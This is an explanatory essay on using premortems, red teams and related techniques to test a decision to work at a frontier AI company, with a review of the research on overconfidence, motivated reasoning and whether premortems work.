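# Using premortems and red-teaming to test a decision to work on frontier AI

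## The decision and how it can be misjudged

In a premortem, a person assumes that a plan has already failed and writes down why. A red team is a group that attacks a plan to find its weaknesses. Both test a decision while it is still open, and they suit the decision whether to take, keep or leave a job at a frontier AI company, one that builds and releases the most capable general AI models of its time. Such a job may let a person reduce the danger from advanced AI, but it may also make them one of the people who bring that danger closer.

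### Frontier AI companies and the work inside them

The companies considered to be at the frontier change from year to year. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as of summer 2024, with Mistral and xAI as contenders. By 2026, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as examples, while the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assessed nine companies, including the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had, with its affiliates, revenues above $500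 million in the previous year. The threshold measures the computing power used to train a model, so a company can cross it and still be behind the leading companies.

Capabilities work is work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or to bring more powerful ones sooner. One example is pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. 80,000 Hours also counts sales, marketing, fundraising, human resources and operations as capabilities work, because their main effect is to help an AI company succeed and so to speed up what it builds.

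Safety work aims mainly to reduce the chance that AI systems cause serious harm. It includes research on alignment (getting a system to do what its makers intend) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), writing rules for releasing models, and protecting models from theft. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) describes analysts who work to stop Anthropic's AI from helping anyone build a weapon.

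Many roles involve both capabilities and safety work. Capabilities work is defined by its effect and safety work by its aim, so a researcher who aims at safety can still speed up the field. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers widely count it as an alignment technique, but it also made models more useful, which attracts customers and further development. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced a move to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude and the written constitution behind it. That job is also hard to classify, since a steadier character makes a model both less likely to do harm and easier to sell. Roles can also shift during hiring. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies that steered applicants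 for risk-reducing jobs towards other ones.

### Reasons for and against

The first argument for joining a frontier AI company is that it can offer a safety researcher stronger models, more computing power, more information and better collaborators than most outside employers. 80,000 Hours argues that some of the work done there reduces risk even if the company as a whole increases it. For example, it guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial however responsible the company is. Good practices may also spread between companies. In summer 2023 Anthropic produced a "responsible scaling policy", a set of precautions that grow stricter as its models grow more capable, and 80,000 Hours thinks it influenced similar schemes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind over the following year. 80,000 Hours considers the hope of improving a company's culture a bonus, and probably not a big reason to join.

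The decision also affects career capital, the skills, contacts and reputation that a person carries into later jobs. For someone starting out, this can matter more than the direct effect of the work. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours applied this reasoning even to capabilities work. About 6,000 authors attended the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, so the adviser argued that one more person adds a six-thousandth to the effort and may learn things worth far more to safety later. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people can use it to justify unethical acts, but does not rule it out.

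The argument against working at these companies is that they are competing to build highly powerful general AI, and most of their jobs help them build it sooner, which leaves everyone less time to make it safe. 80,000 Hours calls this simple argument very powerful, but notes that slower progress now could mean a more sudden jump later, because computing power would keep accumulating in the meantime. An unusually responsible company that stays ahead might also keep less careful ones from setting the pace, if such a company exists.

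The job can also affect the employee's judgement. Pay often rewards people for staying, and some leave later than they think they should, an effect known as "golden handcuffs". Colleagues, most of whom work there because they believe in the company, can change a newcomer's mind through good arguments or simply through regular contact. Some constraints continue after the employee leaves. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and a government or independent evaluator may hesitate to hire someone who still holds shares in a company it scrutinises.

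80,000 Hours' recommendation is "it's complicated". It thinks that a job at a frontier AI company is the best option for some of its readers, but that some of these jobs may be extremely harmful. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work of which "a primary effect is to accelerate progress to transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, while nobody knows how to build it safely. It considers this rule reasonable in many cases but not always decisive, and advises people to avoid roles that accelerate this progress unless they trust the company's leadership a great deal. As alternatives with fewer of the drawbacks, it suggests government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofit evaluators such as METR, think tanks and universities.

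The review is informed opinion that draws on three surveys of people 80,000 Hours regards as experts, and no one has measured the effects it weighs. It discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president. Others reject the middle position. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that one more researcher will not much improve the odds and that the companies' work is irresponsible on balance.

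### What has changed since August 2024

Most of the review's text dates from August 2024, and parts of it are out of date. It described powerful general AI as arriving "potentially in the next few decades". 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) calls it plausible that the companies will get there within ten years. A shorter timeline weakens the case for joining in order to learn, because it leaves less time to use the skills. The review also rated post-training, the refinement of a model after pretraining, as less likely to accelerate progress. Developers have since made models much more capable through reinforcement learning at that stage, so a candidate can no longer assume that a post-training job would accelerate progress less than other roles.

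Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest developers have weakened key safety commitments. Anthropic came first in the institute's index with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. The finding weakens the argument that a responsible company sets an example for the rest, because that argument relied on voluntary policies.

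Some changes favour working inside a frontier AI company. California's law, enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and it provides a way for certain employees' reports to reach state authorities. 80,000 Hours now tells staff at these companies that they have rare influence "that may disappear soon", which is as much a reason to use a position as to take one. Meanwhile, the argument has become public. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how Coxon's resignation over the risk of human extinction, and calls from company chiefs for a slowdown, drew wide attention in September 2026.

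### Overconfidence

Someone who knows all these considerations can still weigh them badly. Overconfidence means being surer of a judgement, or of one's own performance, than the facts warrant. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) showed that researchers had used the word for three different errors.

- Overestimation is rating one's own performance, control or chance of success too high, like a student who believes they got five quiz questions right and got three. A safety researcher overestimates in this sense if they join expecting to delay a dangerous release and turn out to have no say beyond their own team.
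- Overplacement is rating oneself too high against other people. A candidate may grant that high pay clouds most people's judgement and believe, on no special evidence, that it will not cloud theirs.
- Overprecision is giving too narrow a range. When experimenters ask for a range that is 90% sure to contain some figure, such as the length of the Nile, people's ranges contain it less than half the time. A candidate who is 90% sure that safety work will fill between 70% and 90% of their week, and finds after a reorganisation that it fills 30%, has made the same mistake.

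People can overestimate their own performance and still think they are worse than others. This tends to happen on hard tasks, and the reverse tends to happen on easy ones. Moore and Healy explain this by a lack of information. Suppose a person expects to score five on a quiz, finds it very hard and scores two. Their impression of how they did is unreliable, so they guess a score between what they expected and what they sensed, say three. They know even less about how others did, so their guess for others stays closer to five, say four. They have overestimated their own score but still believe they did worse than others.

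Reducing the risk from AI is surely hard. If the pattern found in quizzes carries over, candidates will tend to overestimate how well they will do, and some good ones will decline because they think everyone else is better suited. Resisting colleagues' opinions may feel more like driving or getting along with people, the everyday skills on which studies find the most overplacement (ranking oneself too high relative to others). Applying the quiz findings to careers is a guess, because a career can't be scored as clearly as a quiz.

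### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to reach the conclusions one wants to reach. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) argues that people can believe what they want only if they can build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. This limit makes the bias hard to notice. People search their memory for supporting facts and combine them into new theories. They are left with an "illusion of objectivity" because they do not see that their wish directed the search, or that they could have built a case for the opposite conclusion.

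An engineer might get an offer from a frontier AI company that would triple their salary. They remember the company's safety papers and a thoughtful friend who works there, and they come up with a theory of how their own steadiness will help in a crisis. All of this may be true, but the engineer also knows about the company's broken promises and a friend who quit, and nothing has prompted them to think of either. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has described reasoning this way himself.

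Money is only one possible trigger of motivated reasoning. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the research, also lists threats to a person's identity and simple enjoyment of what one is doing, and notes a dispute over whether identity lies behind all the triggers. If identity matters most, it can bias people for or against the work. A person whose friends all think the companies are reckless has a motive to find reasons to decline, while someone five years into a job may want to conclude that those years did good. The review also treats it as an open question how a researcher can tell whether a given judgement came from motivated reasoning, and a candidate examining their own mind is unlikely to do better.

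People who want a frontier AI job can justify taking it with the replaceability argument, which claims that their work does little harm because someone else would have done it. 80,000 Hours considers this argument weak for several reasons. An offer is some evidence that the candidate would do the work better than the next person in line, and doing harmful work better causes more harm. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, so another willing person means more work gets done. The size of the effect is usually too hard to model to carry much weight, and common-sense morality opposes doing harm even when others would do it. *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026) adds that only a few thousand technical experts know how to pursue superintelligent AI, which makes equally good substitutes less likely for the most specialised jobs. These objections show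 that replacement is incomplete, but not by how much. The replaceability argument also applies to safety work, since someone else might have taken that job too, yet people who use it to excuse a harmful role seldom apply it to a helpful one.

### Why experience corrects the error so poorly

Someone who joins or declines to join a frontier AI company may wait years to learn whether they judged well, whereas a weather forecaster who is too sure of rain finds out the next day. The wait is long because the effects of a research result or a security measure depend on systems that nobody has built yet. Even when evidence arrives, it is ambiguous, because neither person can see what would have happened if they had chosen differently. If no disaster happens, the safety team may have prevented one, or the danger may always have been small. If a model causes harm, the employee can say that the harm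 would have been worse without them, and the person who declined can say that joining would have changed nothing.

People who take a job in frontier AI get only partial evidence of whether they chose well. OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future systems. In spring 2024 several senior members left, citing a lack of support, after the team reportedly did not get what it was promised, and the company then dissolved the team. People who had joined because of that promise now had clear evidence about it, but only after taking the job. An AI-caused catastrophe, the outcome that matters most, would settle for many people at once whether they had chosen well, but in the worst case nobody could act on the answer. The job also changes the person judging the decision, since an employee who reviews it after three years has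 views and savings that the job helped to form.

People usually make a choice like this with a list of pros and cons, written by someone who already wants to take the job or refuse it. An entry such as "May accelerate AI" can stay on the list for weeks without troubling anyone. A premortem is meant to add a story to that entry. The writer assumes the job went wrong and explains which project, promotion and missed warning led to the failure. For an hour, the writer turns the memory search that Kunda describes towards reasons for failure. A red team is meant to add what the writer doesn't know or fails to recall, from people who gain nothing from the answer. When the red team is brought in may matter as much as who is on it. In experiments by Philip Tetlock that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements to others reasoned with less bias if they learned this before seeing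 the evidence, but not if they learned it afterwards.

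## How Klein's premortem works

Gary Klein is a cognitive psychologist who has spent decades studying how experienced people such as firefighters, nurses and pilots make decisions at work. In an interview for the New York Fed's podcast on banking culture, he traced the premortem to his own company in the 1980s. Most of the company's projects went well, but a few disappointed, and the staff would meet afterwards to find out why. Klein wondered why they waited until the end, and moved the discussion to each project's opening meeting.

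The premortem is named after the medical postmortem, from which doctors and relatives learn why a patient died, but too late to help the patient. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), a short article in the *Harvard Business Review*, set out the procedure. Postmortems on failed projects also suffer from hindsight bias. According to Edge's *What scientific term or concept ought to be more widely known* (2017), everyone remembers having thought the disaster almost inevitable. In a premortem, people explain an imagined failure with the same certainty, but while they can still change the plan.

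### The five steps

Klein holds a premortem an hour or two into a project's first meeting, once everyone has heard the plan and knows their own part in it. They need these details to criticise this particular plan, rather than make complaints that would fit any project, such as a shortage of time or money.

The leader then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Klein does this by looking six months or a year ahead in an imaginary crystal ball and reporting a fiasco so painful that colleagues avoid one another's eyes. The ball is infallible, so nobody may reply that the plan would have worked. In the version from Klein's 2003 book *The Power of Intuition*, outlined in the National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, the ball doesn't show the reasons for the failure, so the team has to supply them. The announcement changes the question from what might go wrong to what did go wrong.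 Klein thinks that people do worry about flaws during ordinary planning, but that they unconsciously restrict their thinking because they assume the plan will work.

Everyone then spends two minutes working alone, writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. Klein settled on two minutes by trial, because people were still writing after one minute and many had run out of ideas after more than two. He especially wants the reasons people would normally keep to themselves for fear of being impolitic. At one very large company, an executive suggested that the imagined failure of a billion-dollar environmental project happened because interest waned when the chief executive retired. Another blamed a government agency whose new policies had weakened the business case.

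In this step, each person draws on their own experience to make a list, and working separately protects the lists from conformity. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, explained the danger in *Strategic decisions*, a joint interview with Klein in McKinsey Quarterly. If people guess separately how many coins are in a jar, the average becomes more accurate as more people guess. But if they hear one another, each guess influences the next, so they all tend to err in the same direction.

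The leader next asks each person to read out one reason from their list, beginning with the project manager. Everyone has to give a different reason, and the rounds continue until the group has recorded them all in one common list. Fear of the people in charge can keep staff from speaking openly. Managers often tell staff to speak their minds, but Klein remarks that an employee would be "an idiot" to take this seriously, because there can be repercussions. A manager who starts with a good criticism of their own plan takes that risk first. The fixed order also gives quiet members a turn and stops a talkative one from using up the session.

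Without a revision step, a team could easily leave a premortem discouraged and with its plan unchanged. In the 2007 article, the project manager reviews the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan. The 2003 version is more demanding: the team deals with the two or three most worrying problems, schedules another meeting for the rest, and rereads the list every three or four months to notice any problem that has begun to emerge. Klein later added a second round of writing because some people complained that the exercise worked too well and discouraged a team that had been ready to start. In this round, everyone takes two more minutes to write what they personally could do to prevent the failures on the list.

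### What people keep to themselves

McDermott (2023), who learned the method from Klein, describes a trick Klein played on a class at a 2022 conference. Klein gave the audience time to read the session's agenda, then asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke. When he asked who had silently questioned the agenda, hands shot up. McDermott had thought the order of events looked odd but assumed Klein must have a reason.

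Klein's fullest example comes from a project to make advanced computer algorithms available to military planners of air campaigns. In the premortem, a team member who had said nothing during a lengthy kickoff meeting volunteered that one of the algorithms wouldn't easily fit on some of the laptops used in the field. The software would take hours to run when its users needed quick results, and the project was impractical unless the team found a way around this. The algorithm's developers had already created a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team substituted the shortcut, and the project was highly successful.

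The developers in this story disclosed something they already knew, but Klein doesn't say whether the silent member had worried about the laptops all along or thought of them only during the exercise. The same is unclear in his account of a research project at another organisation, where a senior executive suggested that the project had "failed" because the team had too little time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time constraints in the 90-minute kickoff meeting, and the manager quickly revised the plan. Both are success stories chosen by the method's inventor, and neither has a comparison team that skipped the exercise, so they illustrate how a premortem can help but not how often it does.

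### Kahneman's version

Kahneman popularised the premortem in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, but his version differs from Klein's in when the group meets and what it writes. The group meets when an organisation has almost reached an important decision but hasn't formally committed itself. The blog post *The Premortem* reproduces his script, in which the members imagine that a year has passed and that the organisation carried out the plan as it now exists, with disastrous results. They then take five to ten minutes to write a "brief history of that disaster".

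The timing of a premortem matters for a decision about a job. Klein's teams are about to start work, so they mostly ask how to do the project better, whereas Kahneman's group can still say no. Someone with an unanswered offer from a frontier AI company is in the position Kahneman describes, but if they wait until their first week there to do the exercise, they are closer to Klein's teams.

Kahneman's script also produces a failure history, a short written account of how the decision turned out badly, whereas Klein's procedure produces a list. A story is more specific than a list entry, but in the interview with Klein, Kahneman warned that people feel confident in a simple, coherent story even when it has little basis in reality. He was talking about optimistic stories, but a gloomy one can be coherent too, so a person who writes a vivid failure history may become too sure that the failure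 would happen.

Kahneman thought the premortem's main virtue was that it makes doubt legitimate. As a team converges on a decision, its members gradually stop voicing doubts in public, and colleagues come to treat any remaining doubts as a sign of disloyalty. Eventually only supporters speak, and the group becomes overconfident. Once the leader has asked everyone to explain an imagined failure, a doubter can be honest without seeming disloyal. Kahneman added that the exercise also leads supporters to look for threats they hadn't considered, though he didn't think it gave complete protection against nasty surprises.

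### Two explanations of why it might work

Accounts of the premortem often fail to distinguish its cognitive mechanism from its social one. The cognitive mechanism is prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. Klein claims, based on a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, that people find more causes for an event they treat as certain than for one they treat as possible. Someone who accepts that a plan failed has to keep looking for a reason, whereas someone who only asks whether it could fail may stop at "probably not".

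A premortem also works socially, by changing what people will say in front of others. Teams are usually most harmonious at the start of a project, according to McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, and anyone who raises problems then can seem obstructive. In a premortem, people show they are clever by finding a flaw nobody else has seen, rather than by contributing to a good plan as they would in ordinary planning, and Klein says they start to compete. At a workshop he ran at Columbia Business School, participants hid what they had written.

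If premortems work mainly through the cognitive mechanism, the announcement of certain failure should help even a person who writes in private and shows the result to nobody. If they work mainly through the social mechanism, a leader could get much the same result without the crystal ball by collecting anonymous doubts. Stories like the one about the laptops can't show which mechanism matters more, because both may operate in the same session.

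The cognitive mechanism still works for a person who does the exercise alone, but most of the social mechanism doesn't apply, because they have no manager to fear and no rivals to outdo. They also lose their colleagues' knowledge, which may matter more. The silent member of the air-campaign team could have imagined the project's failure alone for a whole day without learning that the developers had a shortcut.

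The social mechanism may still work a little when someone does a premortem alone. A candidate who has told friends about an exciting offer may avoid thinking about a doubt because taking it seriously would mean an awkward conversation with them. An instruction to explain the failure gives the candidate a reason to write the doubt down. But this is a guess, and Kahneman said he was "really not optimistic" that individuals can debias themselves. He thought almost the only way to learn was to practise criticising other people.

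### Risk lists and worst cases

In the risk analysis that many teams already do before they start, people presume that the plan is sound and list what might disturb it. The National Weather Service's outline of Klein's book calls this kind of analysis generally good, but notes that teams often do it with the subtle message that nobody should find a showstopper, because neither the leaders nor the people who wrote the plan want one. In a premortem, the leader begins by telling the team that the plan has failed, so the team only has to identify the cause.

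One advantage of risk lists over premortems is that a team can record how likely each risk is. A premortem assumes failure, so it can't be used to estimate how likely failure is. A candidate who writes down six convincing reasons why a job went wrong knows better what to watch for, but has learned little about how likely it is to go wrong.

A worst-case scenario also differs from a premortem, because it describes how bad things could get and may leave out how they got there. Someone can picture a catastrophe caused by AI in great detail without working out what their own job contributed to it. The failures that come up in premortems are often much more ordinary. *Bias Busters* describes a technology company designing an analytics system for an aviation programme. After three rounds of reading out reasons, the biggest problems on the whiteboard were getting resources and approvals from senior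 managers and overcoming resistance to learning a new system.

People are also bad at imagining the worst. *Murphyjitsu*, a guide to a planning technique related to the premortem, cites an experiment in which 37 psychology students estimated how long their theses would take if everything went as poorly as it could. Their estimates averaged 48.6 days, but the theses took an average of 55.5 days.

### Murphyjitsu

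Murphyjitsu is a one-person variant of the premortem developed by the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. It is named after Murphy's law, that anything that can go wrong will go wrong. The person chooses a goal and outlines a plan with concrete steps and deadlines, so that they can picture themselves carrying it out. They then imagine a message from the future with the news that months have passed and the plan has failed. If this wouldn't shock them, they invent a plausible story of what stopped them, choose one action that would prevent it, add that action to the plan, and imagine that the new plan has failed as well. They repeat the cycle until a failure would shock them, which is also the stopping rule in *Hammertime Day 10*.

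Suppose an engineer plans to spend two years at a frontier AI company and then move to a nonprofit that evaluates models. They imagine still being at the company after three years, and this doesn't surprise them at all. The most likely explanation is that they got used to the salary, so they decide to live on a nonprofit's pay from the first month. They then imagine the same outcome with that precaution in place. This time the explanation is that their manager offered them a team to lead shortly before they were due to leave, which still sounds quite likely. They add another precaution and repeat the exercise.

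Klein's procedure has no such test. The leader declares the failure once, and participants stop writing when the time is up. Murphyjitsu uses the person's own surprise to judge whether the plan is good enough, so it is only as reliable as that feeling. The guide attributes the feeling to an "inner simulator", an intuitive sense of how things usually go, which people build up from experience. People can feel just as confident about things outside their experience. Many drivers slam on the brakes the first time they skid on ice, because braking has always stopped the car before. The engineer has years of evidence about their own spending and how they handle awkward conversations, but may have none about how a frontier AI company treats a safety objection a week before a launch.

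The feeling is also insensitive to scale. The guide gives the example of people who donate the same amount to save 8,000 birds from oil spills as to save 800,000. A small chance of an enormous harm may therefore feel much like a small chance of a modest one. The stopping rule also suits plans that a person can make almost sure to succeed, such as applying to a school on time. Some good decisions carry a real chance of failure despite every precaution, and a person who went ahead only when failure would shock them would turn down almost any ambitious attempt to reduce the risk from AI.

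The guide tells people to look for both internal and external causes of failure. This is sound advice, since Gandhi (2021) found in *Problems with Premortems* that people doing the exercise tended to blame causes outside their control. The guide openly speculates that imagining a failure works because evolution favoured people who were good at making excuses. If so, that would help explain Gandhi's finding. The guide reports strong anecdotal support for premortems but no formal research.

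In one of its practice questions, the reader imagines their future self telling them that they should absolutely stay in their current job. The reader then asks what went wrong in the future where they left.

### How people misuse the method

When Klein told the New York Fed that he had never seen a premortem fail, he was talking about how readily people get into the exercise. He also said that he hadn't followed up with organisations outside his own companies and couldn't claim that it had helped them.

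Klein clearly believes that people can run a premortem badly. In 2019 he wrote a manuscript called *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid: The Misuse of Premortems on Wall Street* with Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, two former investors who became finance professors. Gandhi still listed it as unpublished in 2021. *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, a Capital Allocators podcast episode with Klein, Sonkin and Johnson, introduces the manuscript as a detailed look at how to run the exercise properly. *The Power of Pre-mortems*, a course from ShadowBox, the company Klein founded, covers what often goes wrong when teams try the method and has students watch a filmed session and pick out the facilitator's mistakes.

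Advice from experienced facilitators suggests some common mistakes in running a premortem. McDermott tells facilitators to push participants beyond answers such as "budget, time, or management", to accept only new reasons as they go around the room, and not to end the session pessimistically. Klein warns that a project leader who fails to open with a good criticism loses credibility. A leader can also undermine the exercise by softening the announcement to "suppose something went wrong", because the team can then go back to defending the plan.

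Kahneman pointed to a limit that matters more for a yes-or-no choice. He guessed that a premortem on a plan about to be adopted generally won't cause anyone to abandon it, and that people will instead make small changes that everyone recognises as improvements. He also said that leaders resist almost every procedure that would expose their judgement to question, but that "people just love the premortem". They may love it partly because it so rarely threatens the decision. Similarly, a candidate who has privately accepted a job before doing the exercise may negotiate a clearer job description and set aside more savings, but never seriously consider declining.

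Premortems also tend to make people risk-averse, which can discourage bold decisions, according to Briefly's *Double-Barreled Pre-Mortems*. Klein's course now teaches a "double-barreled" version that weighs the risks of acting against those of inaction. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, describes another remedy, in which one group explains why the effort was a disaster and another explains why it was a great success. Someone deciding whether to take a job needs at least an account of how declining went wrong as well as one of how accepting did, because otherwise they will leave the risks of declining unexamined.

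## Whether premortems reduce overconfidence

Klein and Kahneman explained why a premortem might help, but relied mostly on stories and experience. Researchers have also run about a dozen experiments on this, mostly with students or online volunteers. People usually have less confidence in a plan after imagining that it failed. There is much less evidence that they judge the plan more accurately, which is what someone deciding about a job needs to do.

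### The 30% figure

People who recommend premortems often cite the 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. According to *The Premortem*, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers counted the reasons but did not assess their quality.

This is the only research that Klein cited in his 2007 article, and he misdescribed it. He wrote that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", but the experiment measured how many reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were correct. For example, a candidate might list ten things that could go wrong with a job, and 13 when told that the job did go wrong. The three extra reasons might all be wrong. To check them, someone would have to wait until the job went wrong, establish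 why, and see whether the true cause was among them.

Other writers have repeated the mistake. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) states that prospective hindsight can improve the ability to identify reasons by 30%, and cites both the experiment and Klein's article. The guide omits the word "correctly" but still presents a longer list of reasons as a greater ability to identify them.

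It is also unclear which part of the instruction produces the extra reasons. In a premortem, a person treats the failure as certain and looks back on it from a later date. *The Premortem* attributes the 1989 result to certainty, but the later premortem trials can't confirm this because their participants were told to do both together. If certainty matters most, a candidate could write "this job will definitely go badly" and explain why. If looking back matters, it would help to choose a date two years away and write in the past tense.

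Research on a related technique suggests that looking back has some effect even without any mention of failure. In backward planning, a person starts at the goal and works through the steps in reverse order. Across the four experiments in *Backward planning*, people who planned this way predicted later finish times than people who planned forwards or in no particular direction. In the fourth experiment, their predictions were also less biased. However, a person can be realistic about when a project will finish without being realistic about whether it is a good idea.

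### When a longer list makes people more confident

Finding more reasons for failure doesn't always make people more cautious. In *Integrating Temporal Biases*, Sanna and Schwarz (2004) studied 227 psychology students who were about to take a real exam or had just learned their grades. They asked some students to list three things that might lead them to do poorly and others to list 12. Four weeks before the exam, students who listed nothing rated their likelihood of success at 8.2 on an 11-point scale, while those who listed three ways to fail rated it at 6.9.

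Asking for 12 ways to fail had the opposite effect. A few minutes before the exam, nerves had reduced the confidence of students who listed nothing to 7.0, but students who had tried to list 12 ways to fail rated theirs at 8.0. The results for study plans were similar. Four weeks before the exam, students who listed nothing predicted, on a combined measure, that they would finish studying 4.4 days early. Those who listed three ways to fail predicted 1.1 days, and those asked for 12 predicted 4.5. The prediction of 1.1 days was much more realistic, since classmates asked just before the exam reported 0.3.

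Sanna and Schwarz explain this by how hard the task feels. Students found it difficult to list 12 ways to fail, and averaged only about ten. They seem to have taken this difficulty as a sign that failure wasn't very likely. If this is right, Klein's instruction to write down every possible reason could reassure someone who keeps trying after running out of ideas. His two-minute limit may prevent that by accident.

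The effect may not be reliable. In *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) failed to reproduce the finding that students become less overconfident by listing reasons they might do poorly. Their conference abstract gives no sample size, so it is hard to tell which result deserves more trust. A candidate loses nothing by stopping when they run out of reasons, but struggling to find a tenth doesn't mean the job is safe.

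### Whether the risks are real and the plans better

The best evidence that premortems uncover real risks comes from an experiment in Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan*, which compared them with brainstorming. The researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. After training in one of the two techniques, each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact, so that it would detonate near a target.

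A panel of senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. A risk counted as a "quality" risk only if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found significantly more of these risks and proposed more effective changes to the plan. Because the scenario came from a real project, the panel could also check whether teams had named its "black swans", the hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic risks that the original project team had missed. The premortem teams did better at this too. This is better evidence for Klein's word "correctly" than the experiment he cited, because the panel compared the teams' lists with what had actually gone wrong.

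The experiment was limited to one scenario and at most 25 teams, since its 101 participants worked in teams of four to six. Brainstorming was also a weak method to compare against. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott note in *Premortem* that an earlier meta-analysis found people produce fewer unique ideas when they brainstorm in groups than alone. Some of the premortem's advantage may therefore come from its silent writing, which a team could add to any method without imagining a failure.

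A field trial with military cadets went further by having teams carry out their plans. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 members of the officer-training programme at Michigan Technological University attempted six unfamiliar challenges in small teams. Each team used a quick version of the premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the rest. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made fewer errors, and they took no longer overall. Because each team used both methods, the result can't be explained by stronger teams choosing one of them. But it may not carry over to a decision to work on frontier AI, because the cadets found out within minutes if a plan was bad and could apply the lesson to the next challenge.

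Two later experiments at the same university compared the premortem with a worst-case exercise. In one, 72 members of university organisations individually evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task. The two methods produced different kinds of reasons and solutions, but the difference in number was not statistically significant. In the other, 82 people evaluated a complicated plan that was new to them, and those who did a premortem gave more reasons.

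These results may differ because people who helped make a plan have already thought about its weaknesses, so any question about failure prompts them to mention those weaknesses. If so, a candidate who has been thinking about an offer for weeks would gain less from a premortem than a friend who has just heard about it. But the experiments also differed in other ways. A premortem may also produce better reasons for failure even when it doesn't produce more of them.

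Practitioners report good results as well. EFCOG, a group of contractors who run energy facilities for the US government, reviewed 39 premortems done over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina, and concluded that the method had greatly improved project teams' ability to identify risks. Projects weren't randomly assigned to use the method, so the review shows that experienced users were satisfied but can't show how much they would have missed without it.

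### How far confidence falls, and how it recovers

Gallop measured risks, changes to the plan and collaboration, but a team can identify risks well and remain overconfident. *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) reported the first trial to focus on confidence. In the trial, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak under five conditions, which included doing a premortem, listing pros and cons, and listing only cons. The premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as either kind of list.

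The comparison with a list of pros and cons is useful because most job candidates would write one anyway. The comparison with a list of cons is even more informative, because students who listed only cons also focused only on weaknesses, so a negative focus can't fully explain why the premortem lowered confidence more. Veinott and colleagues attribute the premortem's effect to that focus combined with the assumption that the failure had certainly happened.

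The students then proposed solutions to the problems they had found, and their confidence rose again, most of all among those who had done the premortem. Some of this recovery is unsurprising, since people whose confidence has fallen furthest have the most room to regain it. The increase may also have been justified, because a plan with its faults corrected deserves more confidence than the original. But nobody tested whether the solutions would have worked.

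After a premortem, a candidate could regain confidence just by thinking of a solution, without noticing the mistake. Suppose they start out 85% confident that a safety job will go well, and fall to 60% after imagining that managers moved them to product work. They then write "get a written promise that I will stay on the safety team" and feel 80% confident. The company hasn't agreed to anything yet, and only its answer could justify the increase. Even if it agrees, a manager may break the promise during a reorganisation.

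People's confidence also recovered in an experiment without premortems. In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008), participants estimated the probability that a spreadsheet they were about to build would contain an error. The average estimate was 56% among those who had received a warning and 37% among those who hadn't. After development, the estimated probability of an error fell to 38%. Some of this drop may have been reasonable, because participants could correct errors as they worked. Still, it suggests that doubts raised before a task can fade once people are busy with it.

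Keysor and colleagues tested whether imagining success affects confidence the same way imagining failure does. They showed 53 students an email in which a university's IT department reported a possible security breach and gave people five days to change their passwords. One group imagined that this plan had failed completely, another imagined that it had succeeded completely, and both gave reasons for the outcome. A control group did an unrelated task. All the students rated their confidence in the plan from 0 to 100 before and after their task.

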